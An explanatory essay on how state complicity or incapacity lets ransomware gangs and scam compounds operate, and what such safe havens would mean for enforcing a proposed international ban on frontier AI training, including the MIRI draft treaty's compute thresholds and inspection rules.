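# State-tolerated criminal safe havens and what they imply for a ban on frontier AI

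## What is a criminal safe haven, and why would it matter to a ban on frontier AI?

A criminal safe haven is a territory where a criminal group can operate with little risk of arrest because the authorities protect it, ignore it or cannot reach it. In May 2024 US prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian citizen, with creating and running LockBit, then one of the most active ransomware groups in the world. Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that the attackers can demand payment. Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, so only the Russian police can arrest Khoroshev while he stays in Russia. In Myanmar, scam compounds grew up around Myawaddy, a town on the Thai border, on land held by armed militias rather than the central government. These compounds are guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, carry out online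 fraud. The central government could do little to enforce an arrest warrant there, even if it wanted to.

The host state is the state on whose territory a group operates. Complicity means that the host state, or officials powerful enough to block enforcement, knowingly protect the group's activity or profit from it. Incapacity means that the host state would stop the activity but lacks the control, skills or money to do so. A case can involve both, as when a government has lost a border district to a militia whose commanders pay some of the government's generals. Indifference, where officials could act but do not bother to, falls between the two and fits neither well.

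The distinction may come to matter for an AI ban, meaning an agreement or law that forbids AI training above a set scale. Some researchers and politicians want one because they fear artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, and think nobody yet knows how to keep such a system under control. No AI ban is in force. If one took effect, a group that wanted to carry on training would need a place where nobody would stop it, and ransomware crews and scam bosses have found such places and kept them for years. Arguments about how far the comparison holds rest on precedent and draft treaties, since no government has yet had to enforce such a ban.

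### Training runs, FLOP and chips

The most detailed draft of an AI ban is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. It contains fifteen articles of treaty text with a commentary on each. Most of its limits apply to training runs and the chips used for them.

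A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers set these numbers through a training run rather than by hand. The computer feeds the model an example, compares its output with the correct one, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this with more examples, often for weeks or months. The draft's definition also includes post-training, the later rounds in which a developer teaches an existing model new skills or behaviors.

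All of this is arithmetic, and FLOP measures the amount. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The FLOP of a training run is a total, like the distance on a car's odometer, while engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. The draft's unit of speed is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia that performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the draft's standard precision. A cluster of assorted chips with the combined speed of 100 H100s counts as 100 H100-equivalents.

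Frontier training, which means training at or near the largest scale and highest capability of its time, takes many chips because a single chip would be far too slow. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about precision and efficiency, one H100 would need 32 years to perform 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need less than twelve days. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models, beginning with GPT-4, had each used more than 10^25 FLOP, which would take one H100 more than three centuries. The chips have to exchange results constantly during training, over much faster links than a finished model needs, so developers usually put them in one building with its own networking, power and cooling.

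### What the MIRI draft would forbid

The draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition of states. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers and coordinates inspections. The limits on training are these:

| Scale of the training run | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No report and no approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report in advance, with code and data; written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques from an approved list |
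| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibition |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model older than the agreement | Prohibition |

Scher and colleagues call 10^22 the "Monitored Threshold", but inspectors from either country can also refuse a run in the middle band. The Technical Body can grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and it can move the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country.

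The upper limit lies well below the frontier, so a group in a safe haven could break the ban without coming anywhere near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the draft would forbid repeating work that several companies have already done. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low partly because nobody can predict what scale of training produces a dangerous model. They also wanted a margin for better training methods, and cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that trend has held since August 2025, a run of 10^24 FLOP today achieves roughly what 4 × 10^24 did then. The draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

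Under the draft's definitions, unauthorised AI development that exceeds the limits still counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its purpose. A fraud syndicate that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model for writing better scam messages would fall into the same class as a secret state programme.

Outsiders cannot tell by looking at a building how many FLOP have been used inside, so the draft also regulates the chips. Any set of AI chips with a combined speed above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that the state has declared to the Technical Body and that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory owns. Chips in different buildings still count as one set if fast links join them or if they work on the same job. Each state has 120 days after the agreement takes effect to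 find its clusters, list them and move them into declared facilities.

The limit of 16 chips is a compromise, because a lower limit would be safer but harder to police. Sixteen H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24, so the chips that stay outside the declared facilities are too slow to be of much use for a prohibited run. Even a limit of 16 is hard to police. Scher and colleagues expect that investigators could find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100.

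### The duty that falls on the host state

The state where the chips are is responsible for almost all enforcement on the ground. Under Article I, each member state must prohibit and prevent work towards superintelligence within its borders. Under Article IV, it must not let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed the training limits. Article V makes it responsible for finding the clusters, and Article IX requires it to have a domestic agency that can punish people for banned research. The coalition's inspectors check that a state has done these things, but they cannot arrest anybody.

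In an appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues rate methods of finding chips by the size of cluster each one suits. Satellite images, which other states can take without permission, work very well at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are of some use at 1,000 and none at 100. Yet 100 H100s could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about four months. To find clusters that small, investigators have to rely on compulsory reporting, sales records, informers, inspections and sting operations against smugglers. Foreign governments can collect some of that information themselves, and a whistleblower might well tip them off, but someone with local authority still has to go in and switch the machines off.

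The draft does provide for challenge inspections, in which a foreign team visits a suspect site at short notice. The United States and China must both agree to the visit, and the host state then has 24 hours to let the team in. A complicit government can refuse, or use that time to warn the operators. Officials from another member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site during those hours, but only if they are already there. An incapable government can agree in good faith and still be unable to get the team into a site guarded by a militia.

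Scher and colleagues recognize that a state may miss clusters by accident or hide them on purpose. They worry more about hiding, and are mainly thinking of American and Chinese suspicions of each other. Their examples of who might defeat the agreement are states outside it and secret state-backed projects inside it. They pay much less attention to private groups that the host state neither runs nor stops, as is usual in a criminal safe haven. The draft's enforcement article does cover such groups, with measures ranging from sanctions to sabotage and military attack.

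Other proposals also rely on the host state. An earlier version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, contains almost word for word the same domestic duty, but gives supervision to a new international agency with a fifteen-member council. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026), who founded the campaign group ControlAI, also expects each member country to prevent the development of superintelligence at home. He proposes that members use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deal with countries outside the treaty.

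At the national level, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would punish people who break or evade the prohibition with up to 20 years in prison, and companies with what Sanders and Casar call the corporate death penalty. These penalties would threaten a firm in San Francisco far more than someone in Khoroshev's position, for whom they would mean one more American indictment.

Supporters of a ban can reply that a haven is useless without chips. A ransomware crew can work from ordinary computers, but frontier training needs hardware from a very narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The draft would track every new AI chip from the factory onwards, with a presumption against selling any to states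 outside the agreement. This reliance on scarce hardware is probably the strongest reason to expect havens to undermine an AI ban less than they undermine laws against cybercrime.

Monitoring new chip production is less effective against chips that buyers already have. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China despite American export controls, and a prohibited training run needs only a tiny fraction of that number. They therefore accept that monitoring new production is not enough and ask every state to find the chips already on its territory, so enforcement again depends on the host state.

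The ban would also have to meet a harder standard than any police force sets itself. Governments live with some ransomware and count it a success when payments fall. Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence, built by anyone anywhere, could end in human extinction, so one unpoliced district is in principle enough to defeat the whole agreement. There is room to doubt this, since a training run just over 10^24 FLOP would yield something like the models of 2025, which large numbers of people have used without catastrophe. A reader who thinks the danger begins at a much higher threshold will worry less about a small cluster in a border town. Havens become more worrying if training keeps getting cheaper. Miotti thinks that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor, and that groups other than states might eventually be able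 to build it.

As of December 2026, no treaty of this kind exists. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development in the United States, but it has not moved since it went to a Senate committee in September. Gioino (*Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, 2026) reports that Sanders will bring it back in January, when Democrats take control of Congress. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026), but he did not ask for a ban. Heads of American companies signed an agreement in September at a meeting President Trump convened, but The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes it as mainly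 about self-regulation.

If governments adopt an AI ban, some of the states that sign it will be unwilling to enforce it and others will be unable to. The difference affects which responses could work. Sanctions may persuade a government that shelters a group for its own reasons, but they won't help if the government has lost control of the district where the group operates. Money, equipment and joint raids could help a government that wants the group gone, but a complicit government would warn the group before a raid. In both cases, the model the group builds is equally dangerous to everyone outside the country.

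## How can outsiders tell a complicit state from an incapable one?

A government that protects a criminal group has good reason to claim that it cannot stop the group, because the claim wards off sanctions and may even bring in foreign aid. Outsiders deciding whether to pressure the government or help it therefore need better evidence than the government's own account. Most of the thinking on how to get such evidence comes from research on cyberattacks and terrorism.

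### Healey's spectrum

Healey (2012), in *Beyond Attribution*, criticized analysts of cyberattacks for assuming that they had to identify the attacking machines before they could hold any country responsible. Jason Healey then ran a cyber policy programme at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. The internet makes machines easy to disguise, so the technical search rarely succeeds. For a government deciding how to respond, he argued, "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?". Investigators may never learn who was at the keyboard, but they can still ask what the government in charge of the territory knew and did. Healey graded the possible answers on a ten-step spectrum:

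| Grade | Name | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State-prohibited | Forbids the attack and helps to stop it |
| 2 | State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Cooperates, but cannot stop the attack |
| 3 | State-ignored | Knows about the attack and takes no official action |
| 4 | State-encouraged | Encourages private attackers as a matter of policy, but leaves the attack to them |
| 5 | State-shaped | Gives private attackers some support |
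| 6 | State-coordinated | Suggests targets, timing or other details to private attackers |
| 7 | State-ordered | Directs private attackers to act on its behalf |
| 8 | State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of members of its own cyber forces, who carry out the attack |
| 9 | State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| 10 | State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private attackers working together |

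Incapacity corresponds to grade 2 and indifference to grade 3. Complicity begins around grade 4, though the grades fit poorly when officials take part for money. A police general who collects rent from a scam compound has not encouraged or ordered any particular fraud, but "ignored" greatly understates the general's involvement.

Writers disagree about how to treat grade 3. The think tank Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) counts only grades 4 to 10 as state-backed, which leaves out governments that merely look away. In *Confronting Passive Sponsors of Terrorism* (2005), by contrast, Daniel Byman, an American scholar of terrorism, defined passive support as knowingly allowing a group to raise money, recruit or enjoy sanctuary without giving it direct aid. He excluded governments that try to suppress a group and fail, those that do not know it is there, and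 those too weak to confront it, such as Somalia's at the time. But he included governments that deliberately avoid building the capacity to act. From abroad, such a government is easy to mistake for a grade 2 host, because it can't stop the group either.

These are political judgements. The legal test for treating a group's acts as the state's own is stricter, and Chatham House (2026) notes that a state's use of cyber proxies does not easily meet it.

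### Will and capacity

Healey's single scale runs from helpful to hostile, with inability as one step along the way. Arsenault and Bacon (2014), in *Disaggregating and Defeating Terrorist Safe Havens*, treat inability as a separate question. They ask whether the host government wants a group gone and, independently, whether it could remove it. Pakistan, as they saw it in 2014, had havens of all three kinds that the grid allows:

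| | The government could remove the group | The government could not remove the group |
|---|---|---|
| **It supports or tolerates the group** | Government-sponsored haven: the Afghan Taliban and its ally, the Haqqani Network | Government-enabled haven: Lashkar-e-Taiba |
| **It opposes the group** | No haven | Contested haven: the Pakistani Taliban |

It makes little sense to call a whole country complicit or incapable, because the answer can differ from one group to the next. Pakistan's army fought the Pakistani Taliban, which attacked Pakistan, but spared the Haqqani Network, which fought in Afghanistan and gave the army some influence there.

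Closing a haven may take a great deal of capacity, even for a government that needed almost none to let it form. Arsenault and Bacon's most instructive case is Lashkar-e-Taiba, which carried out the 2008 Mumbai attacks. The group had a 200-acre headquarters outside Lahore, in a part of Pakistan that the government controlled well, and the army had trained and funded it as a weapon against India. Despite these signs of sponsorship, Arsenault and Bacon class it among the groups that the government could no longer remove. Lashkar had schools, ambulances and a large following, it recruited in the same province as the army, and its members included former officers. An assault might have split the army. Removing the group would also have taken prosecutors, judges and police, all of which Pakistan was short of.

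Complicity and incapacity also reinforce each other. A government that likes having a group around does not spend money on the means to expel it. As the group grows stronger, confronting it becomes riskier, and the government has more reason to leave it alone. Arsenault and Bacon conclude that aid alone won't work in such cases. They would offer help building capacity in exchange for visible steps such as prosecutions and new laws.

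### Why the two are hard to separate

A state's agencies may want different things. Arsenault and Bacon advise looking at whichever institution has the most influence over the haven, which in Pakistan was the army rather than the elected government. If a general protects a group and can block enforcement, the state is complicit even if the prime minister wants the group gone.

Capture can also happen far from the capital. Arsenault and Bacon describe how terrorist groups win over local strongmen with money or armed men, and sometimes by marrying into their families, as al-Qaeda did in Pakistan's tribal areas. A scam syndicate could win over a provincial police chief in much the same way. Ministers would then see their orders go unfulfilled, just as they would if the province had no competent police.

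Greece is the clearest case of a government choosing to be incapable. November 17, a Marxist group with perhaps a few dozen members, committed more than 100 attacks and at least 23 murders between 1975 and 2002. For almost all that time the police caught no members. According to Byman, Greek politicians had deliberately kept the security services divided and weak because the military dictatorship of 1967 to 1974 had used them to crush dissent. Many politicians feared a strong police force more than a few murders. Parliament passed anti-terrorism laws in 1978 and 1990, and the Socialists repealed both. Some officials also sympathized with the group, which put police operations at risk of exposure. The police really were incapable as a result of these political choices, but most of the politicians responsible were not trying to protect the group.

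Other governments could act but pretend they can't. Brookings (2016) compares Yemen with Jordan to show that a government that does nothing can still claim ignorance or incapacity. Terrorist cells operated in both countries. Jordan's government was fighting them hard and Yemen's was choosing not to, but an outsider who only counted cells would have had trouble telling the two governments apart. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, expects the pretence to be most attractive where private hackers are skilled and already share the government's aims. Such a government doesn't need to pay or instruct the hackers, only to avoid prosecuting or extraditing them. It can promise to cooperate while claiming that it cannot find the culprits.

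A government is not necessarily complicit in a group's crimes just because they suit it, though. *From Protest to Power Plant* (Derbyshire, Selck-Paulsson and colleagues, 2025) classifies politically motivated hackers, and rates a group's alignment with its host state's aims separately from the state's involvement. It considers state responsibility only where something is known about the relationship between the two.

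### What outsiders can observe

Foreign police can start by asking the host government for help. Silence is suspicious, but a refusal may have an innocent cause. An American judge once declined to extradite an Irish Republican Army member who had killed a British soldier, because the law then exempted political offences. The United States had the practical means to hand him over, and its government was a close ally of Britain. It did tolerate a good deal of IRA fundraising, but the judge's ruling was poor evidence of that. Smaller requests are more revealing, since a government that cannot extradite its citizens may still be able to preserve a server's records or question a suspect. The best request gives the suspect's name and street address, so that the host cannot claim it was unable to find them. But a complicit host could use those details to warn the suspect, so investigators may not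 want to share them.

An incapable government should also welcome training, equipment and joint investigations. But some refuse out of pride or fear of their own voters, so refusal is weak evidence of complicity. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's ruler after the attacks of 11 September 2001, worried about looking like an American puppet. Accepting help is also weak evidence that a government is willing to act against every group. The United States pledged his government three billion dollars, and Pakistan arrested hundreds of al-Qaeda suspects, including Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks. Over the same period it released many of the militants it had detained over Kashmir, and several banned organizations reopened under new names, so the al-Qaeda arrests were a poor guide to its policy towards other groups.

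Arrest totals are of little use unless they separate owners from workers. Cambodia says it has closed more than 700 scam compounds, and CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026) reports that more than 3,400 suspects were awaiting trial in August. By October the police had arrested hardly any of the powerful people whom the United States links to the business, according to The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026). This suggests that powerful people are being protected, but it could also be that cases against owners take longer, or that owners hide behind front companies and the police lack accountants who can trace them. Arresting one tycoon would not rule out complicity, since a ruling faction may sacrifice a rival and keep its own compounds open. Outsiders can learn more by following the suspects' cases to a verdict and checking whether the compounds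 stay shut. Cambodia has made the second check harder by not publishing a full list of the sites it raided, an omission noted in CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026).

When police arrive and find the suspects gone, outsiders may suspect a tip-off. On one night in July, officers in Phnom Penh inspected 88 flats, hotels and other places and detained five people, all in one apartment, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Cambodian Police Raids Phnom Penh Condo Complex* (2026). Someone may have warned the others, but the police may also have had poor information, the scammers may have left weeks earlier, or there may have been few left to find. Signs of a hurried exit, such as a drop in power use the evening before, would indicate a leak, but not whether it came from, say, a minister or an underpaid clerk. The 24 hours' notice in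 the MIRI draft would make a hurried exit even weaker evidence of complicity.

Land ownership is better evidence in one respect, because the records predate any raid and the police cannot stage them. Reporters found a March 2024 agreement in which a Cambodian tycoon's gambling group rented out buildings in a scam compound at above-market rates (Reuters' *Cambodian tycoon was landlord to Chinese scammers and human traffickers* (2026)). The high rent suggests that the tenants were paying for more than the use of the buildings, but a landlord can still claim not to have known what went on inside. To show that the state is complicit, investigators also need to link the owner to an official who can block enforcement. Land registers in many countries list only a company or a relative of the real owner, so a register that shows no such link proves little.

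When a state starts enforcing its laws only under pressure, that suggests it could have acted all along. One example is Russia's arrest of 14 alleged members of the REvil ransomware gang in January 2022, which SIPRI's *Cyber crossover and its escalatory risks for Europe* (2023) mentions. But pressure often comes with help. Before the 2004 Olympics, Greece faced foreign warnings about terrorism and was also working more closely with American and British agencies. Its police broke up the terrorist group November 17 in 2002, after one of the group's own bombings went wrong. Greater will, greater capacity and luck all contributed, and nobody can say exactly how much each mattered. The best guide is how quickly the state responds. Training detectives takes years, so a government that acts within days of being threatened probably had the means already.

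Late or half-hearted action is harder to interpret. A senior American intelligence official quoted by Byman predicted that Pakistani troops would move into the tribal areas but be "just a bit tardy" whenever they could catch a major target. Byman also notes that those troops were short of helicopters and poorly trained for mountainous terrain, which would delay them even if they wanted to catch the target.

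### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out how far such evidence should shift a judgement. The rule multiplies the odds before an observation by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more probable the observation is under one explanation than under the other:

odds after = odds before × (probability if complicit ÷ probability if incapable)

**Every number in this example is invented.** Suppose a foreign government suspects a host state of protecting a scam compound. For simplicity, assume the host is either complicit or incapable, but not both. The foreign government initially considers the two equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. The host's police then raid the compound and find desks and cables but no people.

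This example assumes that raids find an emptied building 70 percent of the time in complicit states and 30 percent of the time in incapable ones. The first figure is below 100 because protectors sometimes let the police take a few workers for show, and the second is well above zero because weak police forces leak their plans and move slowly. If an outsider initially considers complicity and incapacity equally likely, finding one emptied building raises the odds of complicity from even to 7 to 3 (70 ÷ 30), or from a probability of 50 percent to 70 percent. That is a meaningful increase, but it leaves a 30 percent chance that the state is incapable rather than complicit.

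Now suppose that the police raid two more compounds and find both empty. The same office may have planned all three raids, and one informer there can spoil every one of them. Multiplying the odds by 7/3 for each new raid, which gives almost 13 to 1, or 93 percent, would be correct only if each raid had its own separate chance of a leak.

Imagine 100 complicit and 100 incapable states, where 75 of the complicit states and 25 of the incapable ones have a standing leak in the planning office. Raids find an empty building 90 percent of the time with a leak and 10 percent of the time without one. These assumptions reproduce the 70 and 30 percent for a single raid. But three raids in a row would find empty buildings in about 55 of the complicit states and 18 of the incapable ones. The odds of complicity are therefore 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 percent rather than 93.

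Further raids of the same kind would hardly change that figure. After three empty buildings, the foreign government can be nearly certain that there is a leak. But leaks are only three times as common in complicit states, so the odds of complicity cannot exceed 3 to 1, however many more empty buildings it finds. To learn more, it needs a different kind of evidence. If a land record tied the compound to the police chief's family, and such records were four times as common in complicit states, the odds would rise to 12 to 1, or 92 percent. That figure would be too high if the police chief was also behind the leak, because the two findings would then partly reflect the same fact.

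The conclusion depends on the starting odds as much as on the raids. This example assumes even odds for simplicity, but Canfil suggests estimating beforehand which governments have the means, motive and opportunity to use criminals, to avoid accusing innocent ones. If that estimate had put the chance of complicity at only 20 percent, the first emptied building would have raised it to about 37 percent. A foreign government that imposed sanctions at that point would probably be punishing a host that had protected nobody.

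## Why can ransomware groups operate from Russia?

Russian police regularly catch hackers who rob Russians, so few outsiders believe the police lack the means to catch those who rob foreigners. Outsiders disagree about whether the Kremlin protects these hackers as a matter of policy or individual officers sell them protection.

### How the business divides its work

A ransomware attack is usually the work of several specialists who may never meet. They find one another on Russian-language forums, where they also advertise, leave deposits and take their disputes.

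| Role | Work | What they need from a host state |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Write the ransomware, run the website that threatens to publish stolen files, and rent both to affiliates for a share of each ransom | Safety from arrest, because foreign police often learn their names |
| Affiliates | Break into a victim's network, copy and lock the data, and demand payment | Safety from arrest, though some live outside Russia |
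| Access sellers | Steal passwords or infect office computers, then sell the way in | Safety from arrest, if anyone identifies them |
| Hosts | Rent out servers and ignore complaints about how customers use them | Safety for the owners; the servers can be abroad |
| Launderers | Turn ransoms paid in cryptocurrency into ordinary money | Banks, payment systems and cash offices that regulators leave alone |

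In September 2026 a Zurich court sentenced a Ukrainian programmer to 12 years and nine months for his part in attacks on several firms, according to Swissinfo's *Ukrainian hacker jailed in Switzerland over ransomware attacks* (2026). He had been the main developer of three ransomware programs, but the judge did not think he ran the attacks. InternetUA's *У Швейцарії українського хакера засудили за атаки з програмами-вимагачами* (2026) reports that he gave the programs to organizers whom the court could not identify, and that they chose the victims and managed the extortion. He said he had been a security consultant who knew nothing of any crime, and he can still appeal. Because he lived in Switzerland, the authorities there could arrest and prosecute him.

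Former members of Conti, once among the largest ransomware groups, have faced the same risk. *Ukrainian Conti Ransomware Member Gets 4 Years in US Prison* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that in September an American court sentenced one of them, a Ukrainian, to four years in prison. In November, police in Ukraine searched 66 places and arrested four suspected leading members of a network that includes other former Conti members. *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the network took $40.5 million from at least 28 companies.

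Servers are easier to move than people. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), a report by the American cyber threat intelligence company Recorded Future, gives the example of Aeza, a Russian hosting firm. After the United States sanctioned Aeza in July 2025, the firm moved part of its network to a Serbian company and a British one but kept taking payment through Russian systems. A ransomware group therefore needs a haven for its leaders and money more than for its machines. An illegal AI developer would also need someone to protect the building that held its chips.

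### The unwritten bargain

No Russian official has published the terms on which the state tolerates hackers, so researchers infer them mostly from who gets arrested and who doesn't. Justin Sherman's *Take the Bribe but Watch Your Back* (Atlantic Council DFRLab, 2024) describes three expectations. Hackers should attack mainly foreigners, do nothing to undermine the Kremlin's foreign policy, and respond when the government asks for something. In return, they can usually expect the police to leave them alone and the government not to extradite them. Many also pay an officer for protection, which Sherman likens to a tax.

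The Russian state gains money and a pool of talent by tolerating ransomware groups. Sherman cites one estimate that hackers linked to Russia took 74 percent of the world's ransomware revenue in 2021. Officials can also use these hackers and later deny knowing about their work. Dmitri Alperovitch, formerly of the security firm CrowdStrike, told Fortune (2021) that the Kremlin sometimes lets an arrested hacker choose between prison and working for the state.

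Criminals write the ban on Russian victims into their software. The ransomware group REvil changed its program to avoid Russian-language computers, and most Russian malware has a similar check. Since May 2024, Recorded Future has also seen ransomware operators forbid attacks on the BRICS countries, a group that includes China, India and Brazil. Moscow is on good terms with these governments and might stop protecting a gang that embarrassed it by attacking their countries.

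Hackers who break the rule against targeting Russians risk arrest. In 2012 Russian police arrested eight men who had stolen about $4 million from several dozen banks, some of them Russian, and released a video of one suspect weeping after the raid (Carnegie Endowment, 2018). In August 2026 the FSB, Russia's main domestic security service, arrested more than 20 people at cryptocurrency exchanges in Moscow's financial district, accusing them of laundering money stolen from Russians by telephone (The Moscow Times, *FSB Raids Moscow City Crypto Exchanges Accused of Laundering Stolen Cash*, 2026). In November the Interior Ministry announced that it had stopped a hacking group called Vasya Grek, whose targets included both Russian and foreign companies (Vedomosti, *Полиция задержала хакеров из группировки «Вася Грек»*, 2026).

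Russia protects cybercriminals only while they stay in the country. Between June and early September 2026, other countries extradited three Russians to the United States on cybercrime charges (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June*, 2026). Even having worked for the security services doesn't protect them abroad. In *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand*, Eckel describes a former FSB employee who made that trip and now faces ten years in an American prison. Eckel adds that such arrests have become fairly rare, perhaps because most wanted hackers have learned to stay at home.

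### Evidence of ties to the state

Officials can tolerate a hacker without ever speaking to him, but to task him they have to ask for a particular attack or file. The evidence for tasking varies greatly from group to group.

The evidence of ties to the Russian state is strongest for Evil Corp, a Moscow group run largely by one family, which took $300 million from victims worldwide. Britain's National Crime Agency states in *Evil Corp* (2024) that Russian intelligence services assigned the group cyberattacks and espionage against NATO countries before 2019. The group's founder, Maksim Yakubets, was its main contact with the agencies. His father-in-law, Eduard Benderskiy, a former senior officer of an FSB special unit, used his connections to help build the relationship. After the United States charged and sanctioned members of the group in December 2019, Benderskiy gave its senior members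 security and made sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them.

Journalists had worked out the family tie years earlier. Meduza's *The FSB’s personal hackers* (2019) based this on the bride's patronymic, Eduardovna, which means her father is called Eduard, and on company records that linked her to Benderskiy's businesses. But the marriage does not prove protection, let alone tasking. For evidence of either, readers have to trust the National Crime Agency, which relies partly on police intelligence and does not give a target or date for any operation. Yakubets's father, whom the agency accuses of laundering the group's money, had earlier told reporters he was innocent, according to the BBC's *UK reveals father and son at heart of Evil Corp hackers*.

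In 2017, American prosecutors charged two FSB officers with paying criminal hackers to break into Yahoo. The intruders compromised 500 million accounts. No American court has tried the officers, who were in Russia.

The main evidence about Conti comes from its internal messages, which leaked in 2022. A member known as Professor gave Russian military intelligence, the GRU, a list to review. Some researchers speculate that it listed past victims, from which the GRU could pick new targets. Professor also mentioned "paying" contacts in the SVR, the foreign intelligence service, who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future thinks he was either an informant or was paying bribes to stay out of prison.

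Conti's choice of victims also suggests links to the Russian state. Its members supposedly targeted people at the investigative group Bellingcat for the FSB. In July 2020 they broke into Academi, an American private military contractor, and the Russian government seems to have received some of the files. Outsiders don't know whether an official had asked for the files or the hackers offered them out of patriotism or in the hope of a favour.

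Recorded Future states in its opening summary that leaked messages show direct coordination over tasks, but later calls the evidence that Conti received tasks "anecdotal". The second description is fairer, because hackers have reasons to boast to one another about friends in the security services, and it is uncertain even who some of the aliases refer to. One criminal wrote that Bentley, a leader of Trickbot, the gang whose members developed Conti, had links to the FSB. Recorded Future lists Bentley as an alias of two men, one of whom is Vitaly Kovalev, identified by German authorities as Conti's leader. The National Crime Agency separately states that Kovalev had a relationship with Russian intelligence, so the case against him does not depend on that message alone. *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash, 2026) places Conti in a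 middle group of hackers whom the state does not openly direct but may quietly approve of.

Russia did act against REvil. In January 2022, weeks before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and while the United States was pressing Russia over ransomware, the FSB detained 14 alleged members. In October 2024, a court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years. In June 2025, another court sentenced four more to five years each but freed them because, under Russian rules, their time in detention counted as the full sentence. The charges concerned stolen payment-card data and malware rather than the attacks on foreign companies that had made REvil notorious. Recorded Future reports that REvil members received suspended sentences, which would be more lenient, but it dates the arrests to 2023 and cites only open-source reports.

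These men were held for more than three years, a long time if the arrests were only for show. But Russia prosecuted them only for the less serious accusations and never tried them for the ransomware attacks on American victims. The arrests still frightened other criminals. When police arrested someone connected with REvil in November 2023, members of a different gang, Black Basta, wiped the cryptocurrency wallets and other data they had shared with him.

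### From tolerance to management

Recorded Future has published three reports, titled *Dark Covenant*, on the relationships between the Russian state and cybercriminals. The first, from September 2021, divided these ties into direct associations, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement. It argued that when the authorities don't seriously punish a group, the Kremlin often tolerates or approves of it. The second, from January 2023, covered the war in Ukraine, which had led some gangs to pledge loyalty to the Kremlin and others to split. Recorded Future's analysts thought Russia made a few well-publicized arrests in those years to protect its reputation.

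*Dark Covenant 3.0*, a report published by Recorded Future in October 2025, argues that Russia has moved from passively tolerating cybercriminals to actively managing them. Since 2023, according to the report, Russian authorities have arrested selected criminals, staged some of the arrests for show, and kept protecting groups that are useful to the intelligence services. The report calls this a "managed market".

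Their best example is the contrast between Conti and Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange. In September 2024, as part of Operation Endgame, a police campaign, American and European authorities seized servers and funds belonging to Cryptex and two related payment services. The US government alleges that the three laundered more than a billion dollars. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee, a federal agency separate from the police and the FSB, announced its own case. It said it had arrested nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in roubles, along with cars and property. Sergey Ivanov, the man accused of running the business, was still in custody that December.

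Kovalev and three other Trickbot members were added to the European Union's most-wanted list in May 2025. By that autumn, Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against any of them. Other people connected with Conti had brief encounters with the police, and Russian media reported one arrest in July 2024, but Recorded Future regards most of this as harassment.

Investigators had probably been watching Cryptex for some time and chose that moment to act, since they could hardly have prepared a hundred arrests across several regions in a week. According to Recorded Future, Cryptex became expendable once foreign pressure grew because launderers handle money but produce no intelligence. Conti's members, by contrast, had information to offer. Being useful to the state does not guarantee protection, however. The hosting firm Aeza carried some of the infrastructure for a pro-Kremlin disinformation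 campaign, yet in April 2025 Russian police arrested its chief executive and a co-founder over allegations that it hosted a market for illegal drugs inside Russia.

This account warrants caution because Recorded Future sells its analysis to companies and governments, and outsiders cannot check much of what it collects from closed forums. Its third report also concentrates on people and services that Operation Endgame had targeted, so almost every case in it involves Western pressure. This makes it hard to tell from the report how often Russia acts without such pressure.

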